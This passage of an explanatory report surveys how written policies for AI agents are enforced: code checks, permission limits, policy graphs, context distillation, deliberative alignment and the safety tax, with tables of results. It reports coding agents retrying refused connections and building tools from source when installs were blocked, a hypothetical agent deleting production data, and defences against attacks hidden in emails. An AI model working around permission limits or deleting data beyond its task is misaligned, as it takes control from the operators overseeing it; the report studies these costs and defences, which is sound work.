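A software check covers only the part of a policy that is written as code. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns policies into code automatically. It produced rules from only six of eight sections of an airline's policy and eight of twelve sections of a shop's. The system neither enforced nor measured the clauses it left out, so an agent could break them and still get a perfect compliance score.

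A badly fitting check can also block work that the policy allows. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested ToolGuard, a set of ready-made code checks, on 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4. On tasks where the agent had to avoid a forbidden change, the checks raised success from 86.5% to 96.9%. On tasks where it had to make a permitted change, success fell from 43.3% to 21.2%, which more than cancelled the gain. The checks did make results more consistent, raising the share of tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts from 46% to 52%.

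Checks on single actions also work badly for procedures whose steps must happen in order. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the requirements in a telecom company's policy concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% in the airline's and the shop's policies. When an agent guides a customer through repairing a phone connection, it may skip a diagnostic step without making a tool call that a program could block.

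Kang and colleagues' own system, PolicyGuide, turns the policy into a graph of steps. A second model tracks the agent's position on the graph and sends it instructions for the next step. The researchers also tried putting the graph in the agent's system prompt. The table shows the share of tasks the agent solved in all four attempts.

| Set-up | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the graph | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
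| Graph in the agent's system prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Second model with only the policy text | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Second model with the graph | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

This is some of the best evidence that where a policy is placed matters as well as its content. In the shop, the same graph lowered success by 22.5 points when it was in the agent's prompt and raised it by 15 points when another model kept track of it. The shop and telecom results come from only 40 tasks each, so the drop in the shop amounts to nine tasks. PolicyGuide also needs at least one extra model call for every customer message, and its checks depend on a model's judgement, so unlike a permission, it can't guarantee compliance.

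### What blocked steps cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much strict permissions hindered 12 recent coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents attempted 89 command-line tasks, first with full access and then under company-style limits. The limits let them reach only 205 approved internet domains and write to only a few folders, and blocked anything that required an administrator. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they found out when a command failed.

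Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the limits forbade. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that drop came from the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the remaining 50, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be due to chance. A team can therefore predict much of the drop by checking whether its usual way of doing a job still works under the limits.

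The agents rarely gave up when something blocked them. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections. More runs ended in a timeout (16.4%, up from 12.0%) or a wrong solution (15.5%, up from 12.8%). The increase in cost across all 89 tasks ranged from 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 167% for Grok 4.5. In one task, which involved compiling software, Luna's success rate held steady but its median cost nearly tripled because it built tools from source when it couldn't install them.

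Listing the approved domains in a rule file might have avoided some of this. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test that, but the list would give the agent a fact it can't easily discover, and text of that kind helped most in the earlier experiments. FORGE gives a reason with each refusal, which should also help, though retries still add to the cost. In a medical research system where agents needed approval to open a drug database, FORGE stopped all unapproved access and every answer was still correct, but the cost per run rose by 20%.

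How strict a policy is can matter more than how it is enforced. Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies with GPT-4o on a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails and documents. Both agents with enforcement also had a prompt that repeated the user's request.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Policy that checks the origin of each action | 62.5% | 0.9% |
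| Policy that blocks important actions after any untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strictest policy cost another 29 points of success and stopped hardly any more attacks.

### Training a model to act as if it had the prompt

Context distillation trains a policy into a model. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers with the system prompt, and another copy, the student, is trained to give the same answers without it. The team can then delete the prompt, so it no longer uses tokens.

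Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, improved on an older form in which the student imitated texts the teacher had written. In theirs, the student writes its own answer without the prompt. At each token, the method then compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's:

`loss = average over tokens of KL(student without prompt || teacher with prompt)`

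The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. If the student gives two words a probability of 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. Training lowers it by moving the student's probabilities towards 90% and 10%.

Ye and colleagues distilled a system prompt for medical questions into three small models.

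| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | Older distillation | New distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

The distilled models did better without the prompt than the originals did with it. That doesn't prove the prompt was taking up capacity, because the distilled models had also practised on similar questions. The side effects seem small. After a model learned advice for a simple navigation game, its score on IFEval fell from 67.3% to 67.1% with the new method and to 65.1% with the old one.

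A team that distils a prompt into a model should probably not keep the prompt as a precaution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026, *When Context Returns*) gave distilled models their original prompt or hints again and found that accuracy dropped in 8 of 14 set-ups. The standard method trains the student model only without the prompt, so nothing keeps its behaviour stable when the prompt returns. Their remedy also trains the student to give the same answers with the prompt as without it, and it reduced the damage in 12 of the 14 set-ups.

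Long business policies are harder to distil. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* that some companies' policy prompts already reach about 50,000 tokens. They trained models to recall a policy from a short identifier, which shortened the prompt by up to 97.3%. Ordinary training on worked examples needed a lot of data, and performance fell by up to 46% as the rules went from one level of "if" conditions to three. Generating extra practice for the hardest rules recovered part of the loss.

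A team can edit a prompt in a minute, but changing a policy distilled into the model takes another training run. Many companies that use a closed model can't train it at all.

### Deliberative alignment and the safety tax

Deliberative alignment, introduced by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, trains a model to reason from a written policy. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a reasoning model receives a request and the relevant policies, then writes its reasoning and a final answer. A model then trains on the request, reasoning and answer, without the policy text. It learns to work out which policy applies and how to answer in line with it.

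Training of this sort can damage other abilities. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the damage as a difference between two scores:

`change in reasoning = score after safety training − score before`

If the change is negative, its size is the safety tax. The term comes from *Safety Tax* (2025), in which Huang, Hu and colleagues trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. The SafeChain examples had long reasoning, while the DirectRefusal examples had a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal.

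| Training | Average score on maths and science | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning training only | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal erased everything the model had gained from learning to reason. But this was crude safety training, since the model went through the same 1,000 examples five times with no maths or science mixed in. A model that practises only short, fixed reasoning may well reason less on everything. DeepSeek, by contrast, designed the safety stage for its R1 model to improve reasoning at the same time. Even in Huang and colleagues' tests, SafeChain lowered the science score of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by only 1 point. They suggest the drop was small because another DeepSeek-R1 model had written the examples, so the style was familiar. However,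 the training also made this model less safe than the others.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten examples. The model's average score before safety training was 57.8%.

| Safety examples | Score after training on the originals | Score after training on rewritten examples |
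|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |

Average scores on three safety tests stayed above 96% with both the original and the rewritten examples, so much of the lost performance came from the style of the examples rather than from safety itself. STAR-1, whose reasoning refers to written policies, is the closest of the three datasets to deliberative alignment. In its original form it reduced performance the least, by 17.1 points, but rewriting it recovered only 3.4 of those points.

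Changing the training method may work better still. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The paper reports safety comparable to full training, with reasoning close to the original model's. *SAVeR²* instead uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, on examples of moderate difficulty. The safety tax is therefore a real risk of careless training, but a poor estimate of how much performance a model must lose to follow a policy. The tests also used models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how much today's leading models lose.

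### Principles and firm rules

Developers who train policies into their models must decide how detailed to make them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and it explains the reasons behind what it asks. Anthropic argues that rules don't cover every situation and lead to bad results when a model follows them where they don't serve their purpose. It also worries that a narrow rule could teach a model the wrong values. If Claude had to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

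OpenAI made a similar change in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI argues that instructions can never cover every situation, and that a more capable model needs judgement to handle the rest. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it shortened Claude Code's system prompt.

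The case for firm rules is that they make an agent's behavior easier to predict and audit. An auditor can check from a log whether an agent touched the production database, but auditors may disagree about whether it acted with enough care, as the annotators of customer-service conversations often did. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that rules make violations easier to identify and a model harder to manipulate, and it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons. OpenAI also keeps firm boundaries around its five values. Both companies object mainly to long lists of detailed rules for ordinary situations, where mistakes do little harm and exceptions are common.

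### A rule worth one point of success

When a mistake is expensive, a rule that prevents it can be worth keeping even if it makes the agent worse at its work. Suppose a team runs 10,000 agent tasks a year, and its agent succeeds at 70% of them without a certain rule. About once in 5,000 runs, the agent deletes production data while cleaning up, which costs $50,000 to fix. The team adds the rule "never delete data outside the test database", which the agent follows in 95% of the cases where it matters. Prohibitions may hurt performance less than directives do, but assume this one lowers success to 69% because the agent now leaves some legitimate clean-up jobs unfinished. Each failed task costs $20 of a developer's time.

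| Per year | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 3,000 | 3,100 |
| Cost of failed tasks | $60,000 | $62,000 |
| Expected deletions | 2 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost of deletions | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $160,000 | $67,000 |

In general, a rule like this is worth keeping if

`p × e × L > d × c`

Here `p` is the chance of the accident in one run, `e` is the share of accidents the rule prevents, `L` is the loss from one accident, `d` is the drop in the success rate and `c` is the cost of a failed task. In the example, the rule saves $9.50 and costs $0.20 per run. It would still save more than it costs if the agent deleted data only once in 200,000 runs.

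An ordinary test would probably lead the team to the wrong decision. An accident that happens once in 5,000 runs, on average, has only an 11% chance of occurring in the 600 runs of the pruning procedure described earlier. The team would most likely see no deletions with or without the rule, and might see slightly better results without it. The procedure therefore sets safety rules aside before testing the rest.

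If good backups reduce the cost of a deletion to $1,000, the rule is no longer worth including, because it saves $0.19 per run, slightly less than it costs. The team could also remove the agent's permission to delete production data. That would prevent the accidents that the written rule misses, which is worth up to $5,000 a year minus the cost of any retries. The team could then take the rule out of the prompt and test whether the success rate regains the point it lost.
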